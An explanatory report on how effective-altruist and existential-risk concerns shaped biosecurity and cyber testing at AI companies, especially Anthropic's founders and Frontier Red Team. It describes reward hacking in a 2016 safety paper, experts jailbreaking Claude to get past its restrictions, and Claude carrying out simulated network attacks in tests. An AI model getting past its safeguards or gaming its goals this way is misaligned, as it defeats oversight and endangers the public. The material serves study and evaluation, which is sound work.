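# How people worried about existential risk brought biosecurity and cyber priorities into AI companies

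## What did these people believe before AI companies had safety policies?

Several leading AI companies test powerful new models before release to see whether they could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. In a frontier safety policy, a company names such dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each and commits to a response when a model reaches one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. Some of the people who founded or joined these companies had already believed for years that advanced technology might kill billions of people. This report calls such a person a carrier if the belief came before the job and the job gave them room to act on it. To find out whether carriers are the reason the companies watch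 for biological weapons and cyberattacks, we have to start with what these people believed before any of the policies existed.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A catastrophic risk, the term most company policies use, is a risk of death or destruction on a very large scale, whether or not it includes extinction. But Hao (2025) reports in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of *Empire of AI*, that people in the field often use "catastrophic" for the death of most people and "existential" for the death of everyone. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and then turned against it, argued in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that "humanity's future" in the scholarly definition means one particular utopia, of re-engineered humans spread through space. On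 this reading, failing to reach that utopia counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. People can want to prevent a pandemic without sharing that vision, which probably made "catastrophic" the easier word to put in a company document.

Company policies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under the initials CBRN. The danger these policies address is uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with what that person could do without it. For example, if 10 in 100 untrained volunteers complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 16 in 100 complete it with a search engine and a model, the uplift is six percentage points. A model can produce alarming facts without giving any uplift. Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who studies the AI safety community, pressed this point in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode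 of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She argued that instructions for bioweapons have been online as long as the internet has existed, and that a builder still needs a laboratory and reagents. Her objection is a good one when a model only repeats recipes, but it is weaker when a model can help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

### One list for pandemics and AI

The reasoning that grouped biology and AI together came largely from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose causes. Its basic tool is expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, so by this measure it outranks a disease that is certain to kill one million. The gap is far larger if the calculation includes the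 future generations who would never be born.

Effective altruists also discount for whatever would have happened anyway. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argued in a 2013 paper that a graduate could do forty times more good by getting rich and donating than by working for a charity. In Hao's account of the calculation, the donor pays for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would have joined, so the donor does twenty times as much good. Half of what the graduate would have achieved at that charity would have happened without them, which doubles the figure to forty. The inputs are arbitrary, as Hao says, but the discount is sound, and it also has to be applied when crediting a carrier with a company policy.

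To rank causes, the movement's philosophers asked whether a problem was large in scale, tractable (a reasonable amount of money or work would reduce it) and neglected by other people. In a 2018 TED talk, MacAskill named the areas that ranked highest: global health, factory farming and existential risks, among which he included pandemics, nuclear war and rogue AI. Engineered viruses and rogue AI have little in common technically, but they look almost the same on these criteria because either could kill a vast number of people, nobody can measure the probability of either well, and few people work on them. MacAskill's list did not include cyberattacks, and the early argument for worrying about them came from elsewhere.

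Critics object to the ranking itself. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* argues that large hypothetical numbers only seem neutral and draw attention away from immediate harms that are harder to count. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared EA's work on tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety, and found that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how the movement justifies its giving. Such a movement has an obvious use for members who can hold technical jobs. Mollie Gleiberman, whose work Ahmed summarised for Overthink, argues that EA publicly promotes causes outsiders find sensible, including pandemic prevention, as cover for a core concern with AI that they find strange.

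Spending by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to EA, suggests that biosecurity and AI safety were each a priority in their own right. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of a 2011 partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna. It has been among the largest philanthropic funders of both AI risk reduction and biosecurity since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile of its former head, who now works at Anthropic. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts its support for AI safety research at $336 million. For biosecurity, a summary of the fund's homepage on Longterm Wiki gives more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. The two totals may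 cover different years, and the biosecurity figure is secondhand.

The programmes also overlap. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure how virologists working as a group score on its Virology Capabilities Test, so that researchers could compare AI models' scores with theirs. The grant text, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, lists the study under risks from advanced AI.

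Funding for AI safety rose steeply just before the companies wrote their policies. Hao cites estimates that EA-backed funding exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Part of the increase came from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried announced at the start of 2022 and which dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that November. Ahmed argues that AI risk is therefore no longer neglected. Coefficient Giving disagrees, estimating that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times what donors gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The two sides disagree mostly about how big the risk is, which affects how neglected they consider it.

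### Accidents in 2016, misuse in 2018

Two early papers show what some future company leaders were writing at the time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. The designer may give the robot the wrong goal, so that it knocks over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect), or switches off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The designer may also know the right goal but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. For example, the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask about every object. The learning process may also go wrong, so that the robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, or behaves on a factory floor as it learned to in an office.

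None of this involves a terrorist or hacker. Amodei and colleagues also declined to argue from superintelligence, because they thought such extreme scenarios invite speculation and reduce precision. Later writers have still linked the paper to worries about superintelligence. According to *Mind the Gap!* (2025), it turned the existential worries of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky into a technical research agenda, and the vase is a smaller version of Bostrom's paperclip machine, which consumes the world in pursuit of a harmless-sounding goal. The resemblance is real, but someone reading only the paper could not tell whether its authors feared extinction or just bad engineering.

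*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how people could use AI to hurt others. The report had 26 authors, grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Its main argument is that AI makes attacks cheaper by doing work that would otherwise take skilled labour. Ordinary phishing sends the same fraudulent message to huge numbers of people and fools very few. Spear phishing, where the attacker researches one victim and poses as a friend or colleague, works better but is hard to do at scale because it takes skilled labour. If an AI system does the research and writing, an attacker can send personalised messages to many people.

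They expected the same of hacking. In one of their scenarios, criminals keep updating ransomware called WannaLaugh to exploit software flaws found by machine learning. It infects hundreds of millions of devices and forces tens of millions of people to pay €300 each. They also expected automation to give unskilled attackers abilities that used to require training, an effect now called uplift. Some of their proposals resemble later company practices, including red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and assessing the risks of research before publishing it.

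The paper's three domains are digital, physical and political security (roughly, hacking, drones and propaganda), and do not include biological weapons. So in 2018 there was already a detailed argument within AI research for worrying about cyberattacks. Two of the people who signed the paper came from Endgame, a computer security company whose concern with hacking did not depend on EA. Judging by these two papers, the worry about engineered pandemics was still confined to the philosophers and the funders.

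Eleven of the 26 authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute or Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Many of the people who wrote the two papers already held influential posts at AI companies or later took them.

| Author | Paper | Affiliation on the paper | Position at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2016 and 2018 | Google Brain, then OpenAI | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
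| Chris Olah | 2016 | Google Brain | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Jack Clark | 2018 | OpenAI | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| John Schulman | 2016 | OpenAI | Co-founder of OpenAI, later at Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | 2016 | UC Berkeley | Researcher at OpenAI |
| Miles Brundage | 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute | Policy researcher at OpenAI |
| Helen Toner | 2018 | Open Philanthropy | Board member at OpenAI |
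| Allan Dafoe | 2018 | Future of Humanity Institute and Yale | Governance researcher at Google DeepMind |

The table is only suggestive. Clark and Schulman signed as OpenAI employees, so their signatures show they were interested before the safety policies existed, but not necessarily before they joined OpenAI. And one name among 26 is weak evidence of what that person believed on any particular issue.

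### A community with a career path

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community, the group the people in this section moved in, forms and sustains itself. It covers four sites: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The work began in 2022, Ahmed told Overthink, with the question of who was doing AI safety research on FTX Future Fund grants, and it included the website of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field.

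They concluded that overlapping circles interested in EA, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which secures them a lasting voice in debates about AI. A computer science student enters this community by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joining a campus group, following the forums and taking a job building language models. The 80,000 Hours job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Hao writes that the forums also encouraged people to join the big labs in order to steer them, so at least some recruits took these jobs to change the companies.

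It is hard to tell who was an effective altruist, however. Ahmed kept meeting people who wore EA merchandise but said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. Ahmed also told Hendrix about forum posts that advised people not to mention a project's EA connection, and after FTX collapsed many people dropped the label altogether. A search for self-declared effective altruists will therefore miss some of the people who brought these priorities into AI companies and include others who just liked the community.

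Ahmed and colleagues are critics of the community they describe, and their evidence is qualitative. It shows that the path and the shared ideas exist, but not how many people took the path or what companies did differently once they arrived. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to defining the whole field by catastrophe, and they cite Ahmed and colleagues' description of AI safety practitioners as an example. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) accepts that the community exists but doubts its influence, which seems the right part to doubt.

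### Four tests for a carrier

Calling someone a carrier should take more than a forum account and a copy of *Superintelligence*. Four things have to hold:

1. The belief came before the job. Earlier papers, grants or posts show the person worrying about mass death or extinction before the company hired them, or before they founded it.
2. The job gave them power over policy. They wrote the rules, ran the tests, sat on the board or could block a release.
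3. Documents show the idea passing from the person to the policy, for example in a draft or memo that the published rules follow.
4. The policy would have differed without them.

A historian can settle the first three questions, given enough documents. Answering the last requires estimating how much of this would have happened anyway if the company had hired somebody else, the same discount MacAskill applied to the charity worker. Other things could have produced the same rules, such as models that got better at biology and hacking, pressure from governments, or fear of lawsuits. Cause may also run backwards, because a company that already wants a safety policy will hire people who have thought about one.

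In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said that without these ideologies we "almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now" (artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as people across the board). That may be true, but Torres offered no comparison case to support it. Torres also said that many employees at these companies don't share the ideology or don't know how close they are to it.

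The obvious way to test whether people worried about existential risk brought these priorities into AI companies is to see what a company without such people worries about. If Ahmed and colleagues are right about how widely the community has spread, there may be few companies like that, and those few can copy everyone else's published policies. One partial check is to see what happens to a rule after the person behind it leaves or loses an argument. Another is to treat biology and cyberattack separately, since a software company has commercial reasons to worry about hackers and far fewer to worry about biological viruses.

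## What did Anthropic's founders bring with them from OpenAI?

People who brought concerns about existential risk into an AI company should be easiest to find at Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, having left in large part because they worried about where AI was heading. But what they had said about catastrophe before then varied widely. The written record for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, goes back to 2010, while Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish left little besides technical papers.

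| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Concern about severe AI risk before 2021 | Ties to EA before 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Safety researcher, then vice-president of research | Called human extinction a possible outcome | GiveWell donor, adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice-president of safety and policy | None on record beyond the job itself | GiveWell donor, engaged to Holden Karnofsky by 2017 |
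| Chris Olah | Researcher on how neural networks work inside | Co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | None on record |
| Jared Kaplan | Part-time researcher on scaling | None on record | Open Philanthropy grant for earlier research |
| Tom Brown | First author of the GPT-3 paper | Co-wrote a paper on training AI from human feedback | None on record |
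| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling | None on record | None on record |

Longterm Wiki lists these seven names. Some people also count Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper, as a founder.

Kaplan's motives are the hardest to determine. Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI recommended $55,000 for Kaplan and Brice Ménard, both professors at Johns Hopkins University, to study the principles behind how neural networks train and perform. The grant shows what interested the funder, but it is very little evidence of what Kaplan feared. He was also a close friend of Dario Amodei from graduate school and a former roommate, so friendship may explain his place among the founders as well as ideology does. That leaves three founders with strong EA ties, two of whom are the company's chief executive and its president.

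### Dario Amodei before Anthropic

In June 2010 Dario Amodei was a physics student at Princeton who had been giving money to charities in poor countries since 2006. That month he explained in a guest post for the GiveWell blog, *My donation for 2009*, how he had chosen where to give $10,000. The post doesn't discuss existential risk. It compares two charities, VillageReach and Stop TB. VillageReach improves the delivery of childhood vaccines and, by GiveWell's estimate, prevented an infant's death for about $545. The estimate for Stop TB was $150 to $750 per death prevented, mostly among adults. Amodei judged an adult's death two or three times as bad as an infant's, so Stop TB did more good per dollar by these estimates. He chose VillageReach anyway because fewer steps stood between the money and the vaccinated child, and he assumed that complicated projects go wrong by default. He hoped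 his donation would save 20 children.

He also joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to charity. *Giving What We Can*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the organisation, lists him as a member, and Anthropic's critics say he was the 43rd person to sign. Until late 2014 the pledge covered only global poverty, so signing that early is good evidence that he had ties to EA, but not that he was worried about AI.

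Amodei's tie to Karnofsky was personal as well as professional. In *Exploring Life Sciences Funding*, Karnofsky (2014) called Amodei the most helpful person in his effort to learn how to fund biology and medicine. The two had shared a house since GiveWell moved to San Francisco. Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, recommended readings, answered questions about a cell biology textbook and took Karnofsky to meetings of scientists. He had begun as an informal adviser, but GiveWell had recently started paying him from a Good Ventures grant. They were looking for neglected medical research, not ways to stop an engineered pandemic. Still, it matters that Anthropic's chief executive had worked in biology, because a biologist might ask how well a model can answer questions about viruses even without EA's influence.

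The earliest sign of Amodei's interest in AI risk is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose nonprofit was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that builders had to design a safe AI for safety from the ground up. Amodei doubted it. He imagined Google building a vision system as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical methods that nobody could inspect, and asked whether it would be unsafe to put that system into an otherwise careful design. Yudkowsky was mostly happy to include it, provided that it only perceived things and did not set policy or modify the AI. Amodei was therefore debating the details of AI safety nearly three years before he joined OpenAI, as a sceptic of the field's most pessimistic school.

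MIRI (2016) named Amodei, Olah, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt as technical advisers to Open Philanthropy when it announced a $500,000 grant from the fund. The advisers had reviewed some of MIRI's work and were sceptical or uncertain that it would help to align AI with human values. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI and disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both by then OpenAI researchers, advised the fund and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This is the best single document on the founders' ties to EA, because the fund published it itself when nobody had a reason to hide or exaggerate them.

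In July 2017, Amodei told 80,000 Hours that he could see no reason in principle why an AI as capable as people could not destroy humanity (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He rejected MIRI's view that this was the likely outcome, and thought it perhaps more than 50% likely that the way to make such a system safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared safety work to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke turns out to be from a barbecue. He also worried that a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might deliberately misuse a system that worked perfectly, though he did not mention any particular weapon. In a conversation that same month, summarised in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he argued that the most valuable safety research also solves present-day problems.

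Amodei therefore passes the first test for a carrier. He made his explicit statement about extinction after he joined OpenAI, but more than three years before he started Anthropic.

### The safety group at OpenAI

OpenAI had about 55 staff when Wiblin visited. Its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. One of their first projects was a way to teach an AI a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. An AI agent in a simulated world tries to do a backflip, a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one, and a second system learns to predict the person's choices. The agent then practises using those predictions as feedback. The method worked with human judgements on less than 1% of what the agent did. Brown co-authored the paper. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to make chatbots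 usable.

Backflips were a toy problem, and Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". So the safety researchers worked with Alec Radford, who had built OpenAI's first GPT model, to train larger ones. This work produced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By 2020, according to a Council on Foreign Relations introduction transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei was vice-president of research and had helped to develop both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

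The group was cautious about release. OpenAI had begun by promising to spread AI widely, and Open Philanthropy had disagreed, arguing that institutions might have to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI moved towards that position with GPT-2. It warned that the model could be dangerous, and Clark delayed the release of the code by about nine months. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei argued OpenAI should build GPT-3 as fast as possible but not release it straight away.

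They were much less cautious about publishing methods. In January 2020 four of the seven future founders, Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei, helped write a paper on scaling laws, the regularities that let a developer predict how much a language model will improve with more data, computing power or parameters. Anyone with enough money could now estimate how much improvement it would buy. Withholding a model does little to slow competitors who have read the methods behind it.

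### Why they left

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also played a part.

OpenAI had taken a large investment from Microsoft and in June 2020 began selling access to GPT-3. In Hao's more specific account of the distrust, Altman let opponents of these decisions believe they had a say until it was too late to change course. Several opponents, including Dario Amodei, took their concerns to individual board members. The Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Hao also thinks the split was about power, because Dario Amodei wanted more control over how AI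 developed. The timing of the split followed from the scaling laws. One of those who left said "We're on a clock", since each new model would cost more to train than the last and a latecomer would never catch up.

I doubt that anyone can pull these motives apart.

Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that Dario Amodei saw Altman's evasiveness as a safety problem in itself, because he believed the technology they were building could end humanity. Anthropic's founders, having started a competitor, would also have an obvious interest in describing a power struggle as a matter of principle. Whatever their motives, the quarrel Hao describes was over Microsoft, GPT-3 and Altman, not biosecurity or cybersecurity.

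### The first investors

Anthropic's early money came largely from people who shared its founders' fears. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had earlier bought about 1% of the AI company DeepMind, invested early, and so did Dustin Moskovitz. Sam Bankman-Fried invested later. All three were among effective altruism's largest funders.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows most clearly what a funder of this kind hopes to gain by backing an AI company. The fund wrote that the partnership mattered more to its case for the $30 million grant than the money did. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, jointly oversaw its safety and governance work, and planned to visit about once a week. The fund reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a company at the frontier would influence events far more than any organisation that only studied the risks. The same reasoning favours buying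 a stake in Anthropic, but it had not worked especially well at OpenAI, where several of the people most worried about safety left within four years.

Shares, unlike grants, can make the investor richer. One commenter on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, guessed in 2025 that people aligned with EA held Anthropic shares worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another pointed out that this creates a conflict of interest, because a movement that expects its allies to give away a fortune in Anthropic shares is badly placed to judge Anthropic or propose rules for its competitors. All seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which adds to the conflict.

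### An "outdated term"

When Wired asked about Anthropic's links to effective altruism in 2025, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the terminology, which seemed to her a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

Critics on the EA Forum found this absurd. They pointed out that Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, and that Askell was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and used to be married to William MacAskill. They also listed the investors, the shared house, the many staff from EA organisations, and the backgrounds of the trustees who can appoint Anthropic's directors. One commenter quoted Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, which described the couple as excited about effective altruism.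 Others thought it was unfair to quote a wedding page, though there may be no other easy way to check what she thought of EA at the time.

The replies were more divided than the criticism. One defender argued that the pledges were over ten years old, that plenty of people give to charity without joining a movement, and that someone can care about doing good and honestly not belong to the EA community. An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who did too, took a middle position. The employee considered Anthropic vastly more EA-flavoured than almost any other large company, but vastly less so than an EA organisation. The employee thought the quotations were misleading in isolation and would not have said them, but also thought some of the critics were uncharitable about how hard it is to talk to journalists. The employee also noted that much of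 the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people associated with EA.

Daniela Amodei later gave Time a better answer, comparing her position to sharing parts of a political ideology without joining the party. That fits both the documents and Nolan's finding that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from EA. The argument over the EA label is mostly about whether the founders have been candid. Whether they brought concerns about existential risk into the company depends on what they believed and did before 2021, not on the vocabulary they adopted in 2025.

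### Did they make AI arrive sooner?

A more serious charge is that the founders sped up the technology they feared. In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that his safety work might accelerate AI, though probably not by much. In 2019 he wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips that Microsoft was about to deliver, at a time when doctoral students in leading university labs considered ten chips a luxury. Hao reports that many colleagues doubted it would work and that some wanted to scale up more gradually. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

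Researchers elsewhere noticed the models that Anthropic's founders had worked on at OpenAI. DeepMind put more resources into large language models, and staff at Google and Meta pressed their executives to do the same. The executives mostly resisted until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after the founders had left. The founders had done much of the work on the models that led to the race, though they did not start it alone.

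The founders' main defence is that safety research needs frontier models. Researchers can't study how to give a model human values if it can barely hold a conversation, or find out whether a model would help a bioweapons maker by testing one too weak to help anyone. Amodei also expected that a lead over competitors would give OpenAI time to make its models safe before selling them. This second argument failed because Altman controlled the release and the group had published its methods.

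Anthropic has since made a similar case for itself. In March 2023 it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before any public release. A month later TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as any then available. Karnofsky argued in 2025 that a company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and learn what advanced AI can do. That may be true, but a company could do all of this and still speed up the race.

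The founders' circle had two further arguments. One was that somebody else would have built these models soon anyway. Hao disagrees, citing a Chinese AI researcher who said that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for a technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. The other was the risk of a "hardware overhang". If AI research stalls while chips keep getting cheaper, a later breakthrough could scale up all at once, leaving less time for anyone to adapt. Christiano has since written that this effect looks real in hindsight and probably outweighs all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. Critics answer that buying more chips leads manufacturers to make more, and that anyone in a hurry can use the same excuse.

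The critics are probably right that the founders made large language models arrive sooner, but it is much harder to say how much sooner. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible, so OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, only later or smaller.

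## How did biological and cyber threats become things Anthropic tests for?

Within two years of its founding, Anthropic had started testing whether its models could help people with weapons or hacking. In November 2022, Logan Graham became head of its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous action. Graham told Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, that the team tries to protect people outside Anthropic from the company's products, whereas an ordinary red team protects its own company from attackers.

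Eight months later, on 21 July 2023, Anthropic and six other AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anthropic had nearly finished its first biology project by then, so the promise can't be why the project began.

### 150 hours with biosecurity experts

The project ran for roughly the first half of 2023. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), biosecurity experts, whom Anthropic did not name, spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of a version of Claude that ran without the usual monitoring. They first worked out what kind of information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate it would need to be. Then they learned to jailbreak the model, which means writing prompts that get past its restrictions, and helped turn their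 knowledge into tests that Anthropic could rerun on later models.

In most of the areas tested, the model seldom gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level, but in some it often did. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could already help an attacker more than the internet alone, though probably only slightly, and that the danger could become real in two to three years. It also found that training changes reduced the harmful answers, and that classifiers, separate filters that screen a conversation, made it harder to collect many expert answers in a row.

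The study was small for such a large conclusion. Its 150 hours equal less than four weeks of full-time work for one person. Anthropic also kept the details secret because they were sensitive.

### The forecast of July 2023

Dario Amodei presented the findings to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the day before Anthropic published its summary. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) divided the risks of AI into short-term ones such as bias and misinformation, medium-term ones two to three years away, and long-term ones, including a threat to humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to focus on the medium term, above all on biology. He wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, and that the models of the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three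 years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that models without safeguards would supply all of it.

Amodei also thought it might be best to approach long-term risks such as extinction indirectly, through more imminent, medium-term risks "that serve as practice for them". He considered the long-term risks too abstract and distant for policymakers to work on easily. Anthropic's summary made the same argument about deception by AI systems, since learning to find and block a dangerous biological ability would help a company find and block others.

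This is the clearest document connecting a founder's fear of extinction with a programme of biological tests. Amodei, who ran the company, had said in 2017 that extinction was possible, and here he gave practice for existential risk as a reason to work on nearer dangers. He may also have started with biology because he had trained as a biophysicist, or because senators would listen to a national security argument, whatever he privately feared most. He also noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, had raised similar concerns in the Senate that March.

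### Who paid for the evidence?

That autumn, *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an online post, attacked the evidence for these worries. It followed up every citation about biological weapons in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper that argued some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. According to the post, such evidence has to show that a model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what actually stops them from building a weapon. If 99.9% of the difficulty is in growing, testing and spreading the pathogen, a perfect tutor removes only the other 0.1%.

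The most-cited experiment failed the first standard. Researchers asked three groups of students without scientific training to use chatbots to find out how someone might cause a pandemic, and the chatbots named possible pathogens and described ways to obtain them. But no group tried the same task with a search engine, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbots had helped. A second experiment, which used an open model with its safeguards removed, also lacked this comparison.

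Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy. According to the post, it had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the first experiment's authors worked, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety, which cited that experiment, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. The post's author suggested that Open Philanthropy had either paid for honest research that happened to lack control groups or paid for footnotes to support a ban it already wanted. The author rated Anthropic's findings as the best of the evidence but complained that nobody outside the company could see the data.

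In reply, one commenter agreed that current models didn't seem very useful to bioterrorists and that the published work was biased, but argued that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably help with weapons too. Others said that the policy paper was about future models and explicitly did not claim that existing ones were too risky. A researcher on the second experiment admitted that a search-only group, which the team had considered and decided against, would have made the study more rigorous. The researcher still thought a model was useful as a cheap expert, even if every fact it provides is in a library.

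The complaint about control groups was correct, but the one about funding is weaker. Open Philanthropy also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where a researcher had written a paper arguing that developing a working weapon is a far bigger obstacle than knowing how to make one. A funder that only wanted arguments for a ban would not have needed that paper. But a field that depends on one donor can neglect questions without anyone intending it, and this field had neglected the most important comparison, which was against a control group.

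RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, were already working on better evidence. A commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a related EA Forum post, noted that they were writing up an experiment that compared teams using the internet with teams using the internet and a language model. In January 2024, RAND reported no significant difference between the two groups' plans. This supported the sceptics, although RAND's teams had used models with their safeguards on, so the study could not show what an unrestricted model would do. Anthropic had also put a comparison with a search engine on its list of experiments to run, in the July 2023 summary that the sceptics found thin.

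### How the tests work

A biological uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. The organisers recruit people who don't already know how to do the task and divide them into two groups. The control group can use the internet, while the other group can also use a model with its safeguards removed, because the organisers want to know the most the model could do. Both groups have the same amount of time. Experts grade the results, and the difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

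The graders also have to count critical failures, which are mistakes serious enough to ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps that must all work. If someone gets each step right 90% of the time, the whole plan works only about 35% of the time. If they get each step right 99% of the time, it works about 90% of the time. So a model can score well on a quiz and still be nearly useless to an attacker, and a modest improvement can then make it much more dangerous. This is a good reason to start testing early and to distrust a high quiz score.

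Cyber tests are simpler because the model can carry out the attack itself in a closed environment. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a flaw in some software. The model has to find and exploit the flaw and return the text, which a program can check. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from solving under a quarter of a set of high-school challenges to nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third within five attempts, compared with about 5% for the best Claude model a year earlier. Allowing five attempts raises the score, since a model that succeeds on 8% of its tries has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in five, but a real attacker can usually try more than once too.

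Models may have seen the solutions to public challenges during training, so the team wrote new challenges. It also worked with Carnegie Mellon University on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of about 50 computers where an attacker has to explore, break in and move from machine to machine. Claude could not do this alone in early 2025, but with tools that researchers had written for the purpose, it carried out a simulated attack resembling a well-known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

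A cyber test can show that a model is able to break into a network. Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment in biology, so a biological test only shows that people write better plans, or do better at harmless laboratory work, with a model's help.

### Ten days in February 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a controlled trial suggested that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons, TIME (2026) reports. Five members of the Frontier Red Team learned the results while at a conference in Santa Clara. They spent hours going through the data but could not decide whether the model was safe. Anthropic held the release for ten days, until they were certain.

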